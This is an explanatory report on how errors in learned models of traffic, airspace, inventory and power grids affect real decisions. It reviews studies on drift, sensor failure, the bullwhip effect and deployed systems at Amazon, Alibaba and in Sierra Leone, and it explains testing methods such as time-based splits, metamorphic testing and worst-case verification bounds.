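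Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) simulated a traffic signal controller in *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*. Every 10 seconds, the controller measures the queues and waiting times at each intersection. A neural network then predicts how the queues would change under different sequences of green lights, and the controller uses model predictive control to search for the sequence with the lowest predicted queues and waiting times.

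Errors can arise even when every sensor works. Many roads widen into short turning lanes just before a junction, and detectors that cover only those lanes miss the cars queuing behind them. A controller that minimises the measured queues can therefore look successful while it holds cars where no detector counts them. In a simulation of 21 intersections in Ingolstadt, Germany, a controller without measurements behind the turning lanes left 174 of 4,240 vehicles unable to enter the network. With those measurements, the number fell to 12 and the average trip time dropped from 306 to 233 seconds.

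Nguyen and colleagues also replaced the neural network with a conventional traffic model and kept the same measurements and search. Trips in Ingolstadt took 31% longer, even though the conventional model predicted the queues behind the turning lanes more accurately. In more than half of the situations tested, it predicted the same queue there whichever light turned green, so the prediction could not help the controller choose. On a simple grid of identical intersections, the replacement made trips only 3.3 seconds longer.

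### Crashes and closures

A crash changes how many cars a road can carry, so a model that knows only the usual relation between queues and green lights can make poor choices. These are average trip times on the simulated grid:

| Controller | Mild incident | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed timings | 292 s | 349 s |
| MaxPressure, a rule based on measured queues | 162 s | 282 s |
| IDQN, a learned policy trained without incidents | 152 s | 573 s |
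| Nguyen and colleagues' controller | 139 s | 208 s |

The learned policy IDQN was almost twice as fast as fixed timings in the mild incident but much slower in the severe one. An operator who tested it only on ordinary days and minor crashes would have chosen IDQN.

Severe cases are also rare in real data. *Application and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) examined 2,777 crashes on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area and found that most had only a mild effect on traffic. A model could therefore have a low average error across all crashes and still fail on the worst ones.

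### New roads, new habits and old models

Traffic also changes slowly, as people move house, change jobs or start using a new road. Yin, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From XXLTraffic to EvoXXLTraffic*, built a benchmark from up to 27 years of sensor records in nine Californian districts. For each year they took the first 31 days of records, trained on the earlier part and tested on the last fifth. Each model received an hour of traffic counts and predicted the next hour. These are the average errors in the Bay Area from 2002 to 2025:

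| Method | Error (vehicles per sensor per 5 minutes) |
|---|---|
| Model trained on 2002 and never updated | 42.1 |
| Repeating the last reading | 27.7 |
| Same model, retrained from scratch each year | 22.1 |
| Same model, updated each year | 21.4 |
| PECPM, the best of 13 methods | 20.8 |

The model that nobody updated did worse than repeating the last reading. Changed travel habits explain only part of this. The number of sensors also grew from 1,266 to 4,110, so the old model had to predict traffic at many places that were not in its training data, and the 2002 records were sparse. Still, the model without updates came last among the seven methods the researchers ran in all nine districts.

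A traffic model can stay accurate for months after its training ends. *Reconstructing hourly traffic on every street of a capital* (2026) tested a model that estimates traffic throughout Paris from a limited number of counters. The researchers stopped training it, then gave it data from January to August 2026 and hid a quarter of the counters at a time. Its relative error was slightly higher than in the same months of 2022–2025 for the first two months, and within the earlier range after that. However, all the counters in this test had been part of the training data, and the typical error at such counters is about 100 vehicles an hour. At counters left out of training it is 300 to 350, a larger increase than the move to a new year caused.

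### Failed sensors

In 2026, 1,376 of the 1,579 Paris counters were still reporting, a loss of about 13%. In *A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures*, Hamad, Mutahir and colleagues (2026) measured how such losses can affect forecasts. They trained four models on complete Californian data, then set the readings of randomly chosen sensors to zero.

D2STGNN was the most accurate model on the Bay Area data when every sensor worked. When 10% of the sensors failed, its error quadrupled and it fell to last place. Mamba4Traffic, the runner-up, moved into first place because its error only roughly doubled. Hamad and colleagues set a usability limit based on a 10% error, a common standard in traffic management. Forecasts crossed that limit when 4% to 16% of the sensors had failed, depending on the model and dataset.

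A zero is especially misleading because the model may treat a failed sensor as an empty or blocked road. Replacing the zero with the last good reading might do less harm, but the study did not test this.

### Moving a signal controller out of its simulator

*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports that learned signal control at one simulated intersection reduced delay by 11–32% compared with well-tuned conventional signals that respond to traffic.

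Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Signal*, tested how much of such a gain remains under more realistic conditions. They trained two kinds of controller in one simulation, then ran them in another that differed in one respect, such as noisy sensors, slower signals or snow. The benchmark covers 33 such differences and 10 road networks, which have 1 to 16 signals and are based on places in the United States, Germany and China.

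Delay between a controller's decision and the light's response did the most harm. The controllers made a decision every 10 seconds, but the lights in this test took 20 to 60 seconds to respond, as they can when a countdown has to finish first, and by then the queues had changed. Training a controller with the delay helped only a little. Predicting the traffic at the time the light would change removed most of the harm, even when the real delay was three times as long as the method assumed.

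Nguyen and colleagues' simulations apply each plan immediately, leaving out the time their controller needs to calculate it. On the grid, the calculation takes about 10 seconds and sometimes almost 15.

Sensor failures reduced the signal controllers' performance less than any other sensing problem that Rafi and colleagues tested. This is consistent with the large forecast errors that Hamad and colleagues found, because a worse forecast matters only if it changes which light turns green. In several cases of sensor failure, the controller performed worse with even the best attempted remedy than with none.

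All of these signal studies used a second simulation in place of a real road, so they show which problems to look for, but not how much delay a learned controller would cause or prevent in a real city.

### When drivers absorb an error

Suppose 2,000 cars can take either of two routes, and each route takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. With 1,000 cars on each, every trip takes 20 minutes. If a forecast overstates the time on one route by 4 minutes and all the drivers follow it, they switch until the predicted times are equal, with 800 cars on that route and 1,200 on the other. The true times are then 18 and 22 minutes, so the average trip rises by only 0.4 minutes, to 20.4.

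The average trip lengthens by much less than the error because each car that leaves the first route makes it faster for those that stay. The extra time grows with the square of the error, so an error of 2 minutes adds 0.1 minutes to the average trip and an error of 8 minutes adds 1.6 minutes.

Errors of a few minutes are realistic. *A Graph Neural Network Surrogate Model for Incident-Based Travel Time Prediction* (2026) tested a surrogate on simulated road blockages at 12 locations. Its average error on the affected routes was 2.0 minutes overall and between 0.7 and 3.7 minutes at individual locations. In the two-route example, even a 3.7-minute error would add only about 0.3 minutes to the average trip.

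The delay caused by an error rises quickly once a route is full. Suppose the 2,000 cars set out evenly over an hour, and the second route can carry only 1,100 cars an hour. No queue forms if 1,000 cars take that route, but if 1,200 do, a queue grows to 100 cars by the end of the hour, and cars on that route wait an average of 2.7 minutes. The average trip now takes about 22 minutes, so the same 4-minute error adds five times as much travel time. If the queue reaches back to the junction where the routes divide, it will also delay cars on the other route.

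Drivers can't compensate for a forecast's error if the forecast ignores how they respond to it. If an app shows that one route is a minute faster and all 2,000 drivers take it, the trip takes 30 minutes. The next forecast may then send everyone to the other route, which is now empty. This is performative feedback, in which a forecast changes the traffic it predicts.

### A learned controller on a live motorway

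Engineers can check a digital twin of a road by comparing its traffic with traffic on the real road. *A SUMO-Based Digital Twin for Evaluation of Conventional and Electric Vehicle Networks* (2025) reports that a twin of Dublin's M50 motorway reproduced average speeds with 93.1% accuracy, but its speeds were consistently too low. Such a comparison does not show whether decisions based on the twin would be good.

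The speed-limit system on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, provides evidence from real operation. It is close to a digital twin, but its learned part is a policy that sets speed limits without an explicit forecast.

In *Real-World Deployment and Assessment*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the policy on a simulated 7-mile stretch of the road and tested it on a simulated 17-mile stretch. They then ran it on live sensor data without letting it control the signs. Since 8 March 2024 it has set the speed limits at 67 points along the real 17-mile stretch. Every 30 seconds, each controller selects a limit from 30 to 70 miles per hour based on the speed and density of nearby traffic and the limit chosen at the next sign ahead.

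Fixed rules limit which speeds the controller can choose. If the next sign ahead shows 30 miles per hour, the controller can't choose more than 40, because drivers should not have to slow by more than 10 miles per hour between signs. Up to 98% of the policy's choices go straight to the signs, and other safety rules override the rest. The wider system also recommends actions, such as changing signal timings, to staff at the state's traffic management centre.

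The US Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) summarises Tennessee's evaluation of the system's first year and a half. The system correctly warned of slow traffic 88% of the time, with a false warning rate of 1.6%. While the variable limits were active, crashes fell by 14%, from 18.4 to 15.8 a month. Zhang and colleagues had earlier made a preliminary estimate of a 26% reduction.

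These are real crashes, but the evaluation mainly compares the road before and after the change, so other causes could have contributed to the difference. Tennessee also added cameras, lane-control signs and upgraded signals, and part of the evaluation period came before the learned policy took over. The figures are therefore stronger evidence for the whole programme than for the policy. A direct comparison with the earlier speed-limit algorithm is better evidence for the policy, which responded to unexpected congestion with 75% less delay and gave warnings that were 14% more accurate.

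### Project Bluebird's airspace twin

Project Bluebird is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's main air traffic control company. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's digital twin of the airspace managed by the London Area Control Centre. The twin combines records of more than 20 million flights with live data, including radar positions about every six seconds. It is designed to train and test AI agents that could one day help control aircraft.

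The twin combines a standard set of physical equations for how aircraft climb and descend with speed, thrust and drag learned from past flights. It can generate many plausible paths for the same aircraft, because controllers don't know its exact weight or how its pilot will fly the descent.

The team compared predictions with a week of real flights from 2019. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for the standard model. Controllers normally keep aircraft that are close together horizontally at least 1,000 feet apart vertically. An error of 566 feet per minute that lasted two minutes would exceed that separation, so an agent that relied on a single predicted path could approve an unsafe descent.

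Pepper and colleagues also replayed 31 exercises from NATS's training course for controllers. In every exercise, the average difference from the original simulator was well below the instructors' suggested limits of 500 feet vertically and 2.5 nautical miles horizontally. Each average covers all the aircraft in an exercise, so one aircraft could still have a large error.

Qualified controllers then judged AI agents in the twin, much as they would judge trainees. In January 2025 they rated a rule-based agent unsatisfactory in all four areas of competence. By August they rated an improved version satisfactory in three of the four. Each trial had three 30-minute runs.

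The agents control only simulated aircraft, and human controllers make every decision about real ones. Aerospace America reports that the partners planned an experiment for 2026 in which an agent would receive real-time traffic data. NATS already uses the twin's technology to help recruit new controllers.

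## How do errors in learned demand models affect stock and supply?

A traffic signal system can correct poor timing within minutes, but a shop or clinic that orders too little has to wait for its next delivery. Until then, some customers or patients may not get what they need.

### What a supply-chain twin represents

A supply-chain twin tracks how much of each product is in every warehouse and shop, which orders are on their way, and which routes and suppliers can deliver more. It typically combines sensor data, forecasts and an optimiser, according to *Hybrid Deep Learning Approach for Coupled Demand Forecasting and Supply Chain Optimization* (2026). *Digital Twin AI* (2026) gives two examples. One twin uses temperature and quality data to simulate how refrigerated food cools. The port of Rotterdam has been building the other with IBM to test ways of working more efficiently.

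Much of such a twin is simple bookkeeping. Tomorrow's stock is today's stock minus sales plus deliveries, and sales are the smaller of demand and stock. Engineers use data to learn the parts they can't write down, mainly customer demand and how much suppliers will deliver and when. Some companies also train a policy that places the orders.

Disruptions can take time to travel down a supply chain. *ISOMORPH* (2026), a simulated supply-chain twin, closed a delivery route for 60 days. Stock fell at one location after another further down the chain and began to recover only after the route reopened. When each location's stock fell depended partly on its distance from the closure and on how much stock lay in between, so a distant shop can still be well stocked after its supply has failed.

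### How much to stock

The newsvendor rule is named after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many will sell. It is the same formula that the grid operator used to set its reserve. The best stock level meets demand with probability C_under / (C_under + C_over), where C_under is now the cost of each unit short and C_over is the cost of each unit left over.

The rule follows from considering one extra unit at a time. An extra unit saves C_under if someone wants it and wastes C_over if nobody does, so the seller should add units until the expected saving equals the expected waste.

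Suppose a shop sells a fresh food that lasts one day. Demand averages 100 units with a standard deviation of 20, and a missing unit costs nine times as much as a leftover one. The shop should meet demand with 90% probability, which takes about 126 units if demand is normally distributed. These are the results if a model learns the right average but the wrong standard deviation:

| Learned standard deviation | Stock | Chance of meeting demand | Expected regret per day |
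|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 113 | 74% | 9.3 |
| 20 (correct) | 126 | 90% | 0 |
| 30 | 138 | 97% | 5.4 |

One unit of regret equals the cost of one leftover item. With a learned deviation of 10, average unmet demand rises from 0.9 to 3.2 units a day, but a test of the model's average forecast would not detect the error.

### Why sales records hide unmet demand

Most shops record what they sold, but not what customers would have bought if more had been in stock. *The Data Debt of Stockouts* (2026) points out that if a shop sells four units and has stock left, demand was four, but if it sells out, demand was at least four. Sales records therefore understate demand on the busiest days, so the missing demand is not a random sample.

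Suppose the shop in the example has been stocking 100 units a day. It sells out on half of all days, so the 90th percentile of its sales is 100, while the 90th percentile of demand is 126. A model that treats sales as demand would keep recommending 100 units however often it was retrained. The expected regret is about 45 a day. If late deliveries cut the stock to 90 for long enough to fill the training data, the recommendation would fall to 90 and stay there.

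Online retailers have other evidence of demand. Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, describe how Amazon uses visits to the pages of sold-out products to estimate lost sales. If 5% of visitors buy a product when it is available, 400 visits after it sells out suggest about 20 lost sales. This could be too high if the same people keep coming back to check. The Chinese retailer Alibaba extrapolates from the time of day when a product ran out.

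A pharmacy may have no such records. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting medicine sales, notes that stock levels alone do not show how many sales a pharmacy lost. It therefore labels stockouts, closed outlets and incomplete data separately instead of treating them as zero demand. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (2025) provides hourly sales data for fresh food with the stockouts marked, so researchers can estimate the hidden demand before they forecast.

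### The bullwhip effect

Orders often vary more than the demand behind them, and the swings grow with each step from the shop back to the factory. This is the bullwhip effect, and forecasting is one of its causes.

Suppose a retailer forecasts weekly demand as the average of the last four weeks and keeps enough stock, including orders on the way, to cover two weeks. Demand is normally 100 units a week but jumps to 120 for one week. The forecast rises by 5, so the target stock rises by 10. The retailer orders 130 units to replace the 120 it sold and reach the new target, so orders rise by 30 when demand rises by 20. Four weeks later, the unusual week drops out of the average, the target falls by 10, and the retailer orders 90 units even though demand is back at 100.

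Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, studied this effect mathematically. If the retailer averages the last p periods and its stock has to cover L periods (the delivery time plus one), then

variance of orders / variance of demand ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

For L = 2 and p = 4, the lower bound is 2.5. The bound assumes that demand in each period is independent and symmetrically distributed, and that the retailer can return excess stock for free. Averaging over 12 periods instead of 4 would reduce the bound to about 1.4, but the forecast would respond more slowly to a lasting change in demand. The same tradeoff applies to a learned forecast, because the more it changes after one surprising week, the more it amplifies the surprise.

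The effect multiplies at each stage if each company forecasts only from the orders it receives. In a three-stage chain with L = 2 and p = 4 throughout, the variance grows by a factor of at least 2.5³, or about 15.6. Sharing the retailer's demand forecast with the other two companies reduces this growth but does not remove it. A formula in Simchi-Levi's lecture *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information* gives a factor of 8.5 in that case.

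People add to the swings by overlooking orders that are still on the way. Researchers study this with the beer game, in which players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) describes an experiment by Croson and Donohue that removed forecasting and the other standard operational causes of the bullwhip effect, such as ordering in batches. The effect remained, partly because players did not fully count incoming stock.

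AI agents built on language models can also amplify swings in demand. In simulations of a disrupted supply chain in *MANGO Arena* (2026), the variance of the agents' retail orders was 7 to 25 times that of demand, compared with 6 to 7 times for a standard rule that tops stock up to a target. The agents still met at least 94% of customer demand in every game, so a retailer that tracked only how well it served its customers could miss the problems its orders were causing its suppliers.

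### Sudden changes in demand

The COVID-19 pandemic caused a large distribution shift in 2020. Panic buying emptied some shelves while other products sat unsold, according to Harvard Business Review's *Predicting Consumer Demand in an Unpredictable World*. Dan Mitchell of the analytics company SAS told Supply Chain Dive that retailers' own sales and stock data were a poor guide to what was happening. SAS added internet searches, case numbers and lockdowns to its models. RetailWire's *When will predictive models become more predictable?* (2021) reports that retailers had to keep retraining their models as past data became unreliable.

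These industry accounts do not measure how much the forecast errors cost. Retraining could also cause errors. A household that bought three months of toilet paper in March would need none in April, so a model retrained on March's sales would order too much.

Haines and Baisa (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Control under Regime-Switching Demand*, simulated a milder problem. Average demand switched without warning between 5 and 25 units a day, about every 33 days. They compared a fixed rule, tuned separately for each delivery time, with two learned ordering policies. One policy saw only the last five days of demand, and the other also had a memory of earlier days. These are their average scores, which are based on profit:

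| Delivery time | Fixed rule | Learned, no memory | Learned, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 1,625 | 1,724 | 1,738 |
| 3 days | 771 | 1,004 | 1,185 |
| 6 days | 137 | 431 | 777 |
| 10 days | −201 | 151 | 329 |

Memory made no significant difference when deliveries were immediate. It mattered more with long delivery times, when an order placed during high demand could arrive after demand had dropped. But when deliveries took ten days, the policy with memory met only 74% of demand. It was the most profitable of the three policies at the simulated prices, but a hospital would put a much higher cost on a shortage.

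Haines and Baisa also trained and tested the policies on the same switching process, so their results show how well a policy handles the kind of change it was trained on. *Distributionally Robust Dynamic Inventory Control* (2026) tested policies on demand that behaved differently from the data used to fit them. Under the original conditions, a policy that relied on recent demand cost 4% less than one that treated each period as independent. When demand became independent, so that recent demand no longer helped predict future demand, it cost 2.5% more.

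### Learned ordering at Amazon and Alibaba

Amazon tested a learned ordering policy on 10,000 products for 26 weeks. Madeka and colleagues randomly assigned some products to the learned policy and the rest to the company's existing system, which used a version of the newsvendor rule. The learned policy held about 12% less stock (plus or minus 6 percentage points), with no significant change in revenue.

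The learned policy's results were less impressive in the live trial than in the earlier replay. On 19 weeks of past data, it earned 79% of what perfect foresight would have earned, compared with 65% for the newsvendor policy. In the live trial, it reduced stock by 15.2%, but its reward (sales revenue minus the cost of purchases) did not change significantly, according to *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues, 2023).

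One weakness was that the training simulator assumed suppliers always delivered the full order in one shipment. If the shop in the newsvendor example orders 126 units and receives only 80% of them, its chance of meeting demand falls from 90% to about 51%, even with a perfect demand forecast. Andaz and colleagues therefore trained a second model on past purchase orders to simulate partial and split deliveries, and used it to train a new ordering policy.

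In a replay, the new policy earned 18% more than the newsvendor baseline, while the old one earned 10% more. The replay used the new delivery model, which favours the policy trained with it. In two further randomised trials, each covering thousands of products for several months, the gains in reward were smaller, at 3.5% and 2.7%, and stock rose by 11.1% and 3.3%. These results come from real operation with a proper comparison group and support a modest benefit.

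Alibaba uses learned ordering more widely. By October 2025 a single policy managed more than a million combinations of product and warehouse, according to Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*. The neural network does not choose the order directly. It sets a target for total stock, and the system orders

max(target − stock on hand and on the way, 0).

This formula always counts incoming stock, which players of the beer game tend to forget. It also made the policy easier to train.

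The evidence for Alibaba's savings is weaker than the evidence for Amazon's. In a 2024 pilot, the time products spent in stock fell by 9.5 days relative to other products, but the company had picked products with obvious problems, and some of those products might have improved anyway. After the main rollout in April 2025, Xie and colleagues compared the actual results with a simulation of the old system. Products spent one to two days less in stock than in the simulation, with no noticeable difference in stockouts.

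### Medicines in Sierra Leone

Sierra Leone provides free medicines to pregnant women and young children, but delivers them to clinics only once a quarter. Officials estimated that about 42% of clinics' requests went unfilled, even though some clinics had more than they needed. In *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning*, Chung, Bayoh and colleagues (2026) built a system that forecasts each clinic's demand and divides the available stock among the clinics. They had at most 37 months of data for each product at each clinic, so they trained on many clinics together. They also gave more weight to clinics likely to run short, which is a form of decision-focused learning.

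In 2023 the government used the system in 5 of 16 districts, chosen at random. Patients there received an estimated 19% more of the medicines than they would have otherwise. Stockouts fell by 4.6%, but this could have been chance. Chung and colleagues argue that stockouts are a poor target because a planner could reduce them by sending nothing to a few large hospitals and fully stocking every small clinic.

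The team could not observe how many patients left without medicine, so it measured consumption instead. Five districts is also a small number, although comparisons with other medicines and with clinics just across district borders gave similar results. The trial tested the whole system against the old spreadsheet-based process, so it does not show how much of the gain came from better forecasts.

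### When planners change the forecast

District planners in Sierra Leone could override the system but mostly followed it. This could be because its advice was good or because of automation bias. In many companies, by contrast, planners routinely change the computer's forecasts, for example because they know about a promotion.

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined data on about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' changes to computer forecasts typically improved accuracy for only slightly more than half of products. Lowering a forecast usually helped, especially when the change was large, while raising one was more likely to make it worse. There was little evidence that planners made good use of information the computer lacked. Statistically correcting the bias in their adjusted forecasts improved accuracy.

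A less accurate forecast can lead to a better order. Suppose a planner in the newsvendor example raises the average forecast from the correct value of 100 to 110. If the model has learned a standard deviation of 10 instead of the correct 20, the order rises from 113 to 123 and the expected regret falls from 9.3 to 0.4, because the planner's error offsets the model's. If the model has learned the correct deviation, the order rises from 126 to 136 and the expected regret rises from 0 to 3.5, because the order now includes two safety margins, one from the newsvendor rule and one from the planner.

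## Which tests find a model's errors before it is used?

In the newsvendor example, a model with the right average demand but the wrong standard deviation would pass a test of its average forecast and still lead to orders that are too small. Engineers can catch many such errors before a model is used, but only if the tests resemble the conditions it will be used in and the decisions it will be used for.

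### What a random test set misses

Engineers usually set aside perhaps 20% of the records at random, train the model on the rest and measure its average error on those set aside. This catches a model that has memorised its training examples. It doesn't show how the model will perform in new conditions, because both sets of records come from the same conditions. In ML-OPF-Bench, the plain neural network's error was 0.3% on this kind of test and 87% under heavy load.

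Records from neighbouring hours are very similar. If engineers set aside a random 20% of a year's hourly demand records for testing, about 96% of the test hours will have the hour before or after them in the training set. A flexible model can then do well on the test partly by reproducing what it learned about that particular day, which it cannot do for future days.

An average also hides rare failures. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 hours, 5 of them in extreme cold, and the model's error is 2% in ordinary hours and 15% in the cold. The average error is 2.07%. If the error in the cold doubled to 30%, the average would rise only to 2.14%.

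### Splits by time, event and network layout

A fairer test of a forecast uses earlier records for training and later ones for testing. With an expanding window, engineers train on January to June and test on July, then train on January to July and test on August, and so on. *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting* (2023) reports that NESO, Great Britain's electricity system operator, used this method for models that recommend how much reserve to hold. Each input must be the value available when the forecast was due, or future information can leak into the test, as in Golkar and colleagues' deliberately flawed outage model.

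Splitting the data by time gives a hard test only if the later period includes difficult conditions. Testing a demand model on a mild winter would reveal little about how it would perform in another Winter Storm Elliott. Engineers can therefore keep whole events out of the training data and test the model on them. Many of Golkar and colleagues' tropical cyclone cases, for example, come from the same few hurricanes. A random split would put one county's Hurricane Helene case in the training set and the next county's in the test set.

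The number of separate events in a test limits what it can prove. If a model gets through 18 independent storms without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 15% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 storms without a failure.

Engineers should also test a power-flow surrogate on whole network layouts withheld from training. Jolotia and Pareek's surrogate became about a hundred times less accurate when the most heavily loaded line failed, and a random split of cases from the intact grid would have missed this. A traffic model needs a similar test, at counters withheld from training, to estimate its error in places with no counters. The Paris model's typical error was about three times as large at withheld counters.

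These splits often withhold the storms and layouts from which the model could learn most. To use those data too, engineers can train a model without each major storm in turn, test it on that storm, and then train the final model on everything. The results show how well the training method copes with an unfamiliar storm, but nobody has tested the final model on one.

### Valid for a stated purpose and range

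The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of check:

- Verification checks whether a program correctly solves the equations of the mathematical model.
- Validation measures how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended uses.
- Uncertainty quantification estimates how far the results could be from the truth and how much each source of uncertainty contributes.

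A model can pass verification and fail validation. For example, a surrogate for the Bornholm grid could reproduce the solver's voltages almost perfectly, but if the assumed power factor is wrong, both will be wrong about the real voltages. Engineers can test the model's uncertainty estimates by checking, for each type of event, how often its prediction intervals contain the true value.

A twin can be valid for one purpose and not for another. Suppose a surrogate's estimates of line loading can be off by 3 percentage points. That may be accurate enough to choose which of 10,000 planning cases a solver should check, but not to decide whether a line at 89% of its rating needs relief. The National Academies recommend choosing a level of detail that makes the twin "fit for purpose", given the accuracy the decision requires, the available computing power and the acceptable cost. If the purpose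 changes, engineers have to reconsider the level of detail.

The range of conditions matters as much as the purpose. A speaker at a National Academies workshop argued that a twin's limitations define the range in which people can have confidence in its answers, and that confidence may vary within that range. An engineer could, for example, write the range down as "for screening single-line failures on the present layout, with demand between 60% and 100% of the winter peak". An operator could then see that the test results do not cover a day when demand reaches 110%.

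Surrogates particularly need such a statement because people use twins to explore "what if" questions far from the training data. The National Academies found little theory for choosing a surrogate that will extrapolate well, so engineers have to rely mainly on tests.

The original validation can also go out of date. New sensors, repairs to the physical system and updates to the model can change the result, so the National Academies call for continual checks. They also found that engineers have no common standard for reporting these checks.

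### The same grid in a different file

Most tests compare a model's answer with the correct one, which may be slow or impossible to obtain. In metamorphic testing, engineers instead change the input in a way that should have a known effect on the answer, then check for that effect.

Suppose an engineer reorders the points of the three-point grid from the power-flow example in the data file. The grid is the same, so the best plan is still 90 megawatts from A and 60 from B. If a surrogate gives 90 and 60 for the original file but 85 and 65 for the reordered one, the engineer can tell that something is wrong without knowing the correct plan.

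In *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, Peng and Jagadeesan Nair (2026) applied 13 such tests, called relations. Eight change how the file describes the grid, for example by reordering the rows, swapping which end of a line comes first, or changing which bus has an angle of zero. The other five change the list of equipment but not the overall electrical problem. One splits a device into several with the same total, and another records a load as a generator with negative output.

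They measured the disagreement as

Δ = the largest value of MAE(P f(T d), f(d)) / 10⁻⁶ across four types of output.

Here d is the original file, T re-encodes it, f is the surrogate, and P returns the results to their original form. MAE is the average absolute difference between the two answers. The four types of output are voltage magnitude, voltage angle, and the generators' active and reactive power. A Δ above 1 is a failure. To check that the re-encoded problems were equivalent, the researchers also solved a sample of them with a conventional solver.

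All 17 configurations tested failed at least six relations. The threshold is very strict. For generator output on the usual 100-megawatt scale, it is an average difference of 100 watts, which no operator would notice. But every configuration still failed at least four relations with a threshold 1,000 times looser.

Only two of the 17 configurations, GridSFM-Open and LUMINA-2M, were trained models that developers had released. The other 15 had random weights. A failure in an untrained network proves that its design does not guarantee consistent answers, but it doesn't show how inconsistent the network would be after training. For each released model, the trained and untrained versions failed the same relations, and training usually made the disagreement larger, typically by a factor of six to eight. This is partly because an untrained network can give nearly the same useless answer to every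 input, which makes it look consistent.

Re-encoding the file can change a plan considerably. Reordering its rows changed the generating cost implied by GridSFM-Open's predictions by a median of 23% of the solver's cost, and adding a separate, unconnected grid changed it by 50%. None of these predictions was feasible, so the percentages measure how sensitive the model is to the file rather than how much money an operator would lose.

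The researchers traced much of GridSFM-Open's inconsistency to an indexing bug in the software that prepares its inputs. The software joins a list of power lines to a list of transformers. To number the transformers correctly, it has to count the lines before them, but it counts the lists before them instead. With 100 lines, the first transformer should be number 101, but the bug would make it number 2.

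The software also contained three questionable choices, such as letting bus numbering influence which buses it used to summarise the grid. In one test case, replacing the affected inputs with consistent ones almost eliminated the disagreement. But nobody has yet tested a repaired model, and the model may need retraining because it was trained on the faulty inputs.

An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss such a bug, because the same software prepares both the training and test data. Changing the processor can expose a similar weakness. One of the networks in the study uses a mathematical summary of the grid's layout, which a graphics processor calculated during training. When an ordinary processor calculated the summary instead, the average error rose sevenfold, from 0.0125 to 0.0885, even though the trained network was unchanged. Engineers should therefore test a model on the hardware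 and software that will run it in the control room.

Peng and Jagadeesan Nair also trained four models on re-encoded grids. This reduced three of the models' errors on re-encoded cases, although the processor mismatch accounted for most of the largest reduction. The typical disagreement was still at least 563 times the threshold, and every prediction remained infeasible.

Metamorphic testing cannot find an error that does not change when the file describes the same grid differently. A surrogate that always recommended 100 megawatts from A and 50 from B would pass, even though that plan overloads a line.

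### Bounding the worst case

Worst-case verification calculates an upper limit on a network's error across a defined range of inputs. This covers the inputs between test cases, which even a very large test set leaves unchecked.

Suppose a small network predicts the flow on a line from demand d, which can be anything from 100 to 200 megawatts:

flow = 0.6d − 0.6 × max(0, d − 150).

The line's limit is 95 megawatts. A quick bound on the flow takes the worst value of each term separately. The first term is at most 120 and the second subtracts at least 0, so the flow cannot exceed 120 megawatts. This bound is correct, but it is loose because the two worst values cannot occur at the same demand, and it is too far above the limit to prove that the line is safe.

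Splitting the demand range at 150 gives the exact maximum of the predicted flow, which is 90 megawatts. Below 150, the second term is zero and the flow is at most 90. Above 150, the increases in the two terms cancel and the flow is exactly 90. Real networks have hundreds of such switching points, so the number of pieces can become unmanageable, and engineers often have to settle for a loose bound.

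Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, applied this approach to networks for grids with 57 to 793 buses. The demand at each location could vary between 60% and 100% of its normal maximum. One version of each network had ordinary training with penalties for broken limits. For the other, the team also calculated bounds on the worst violations during training and penalised those. These are the results for networks that predict the voltage at every bus, with violations as a percentage of nominal voltage:

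| Buses | Worst voltage violation in 5,000 tests, ordinary training | Upper bound, ordinary training | Upper bound, trained with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0% | 344% | 13% |
| 118 | 3% | 132% | 38% |
| 300 | 13% | 273% | 37% |
| 793 | 1% | 5,300% | 35% |

With ordinary training, the true worst case lies between the test result and the bound. Sampling may therefore have missed serious violations, but the gap between the two doesn't show how serious they are, because some bounds are extremely loose. On the 793-bus grid, the bound on how far a generator could exceed its active-power limit was about 380,000 megawatts, nearly 30 times the grid's total demand.

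Training with the bounds reduced the largest possible violations by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 in most cases. For the 57-bus grid, the predicted voltages then provably never imply an overloaded line anywhere in the range. But a possible voltage violation of 35% is still far too large for a control room, where the permitted band may extend only 5% either side of nominal.

Lowering the bound also does not guarantee better results in practice. On the 793-bus grid, the worst voltage violation in the 5,000 test cases rose from 1% to 5%. The predicted voltages also matched the demand at individual locations less well, and the average match for active power fell from 89.5% to 84.9%. The proofs apply to line flows calculated from the predicted voltages, so the real flows may differ if those voltages do not match the real demand.

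The networks were small, with three hidden layers of at most 250 units, and the team set half of the weights to zero. On the largest grid, training with bounds took about 28 hours, 42% longer than training without them. The team had to stop the search for tighter bounds after 100 or 300 seconds, and found the generator limits especially hard to verify.

The team's other design predicts only generator settings, and a power-flow solver computes the rest. The bounds can't be extended through the solver, so they cover the generators but not the line flows or the voltages elsewhere.

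These guarantees apply only within the chosen range, so they do not cover demand above the normal maximum or a grid that has lost a line.

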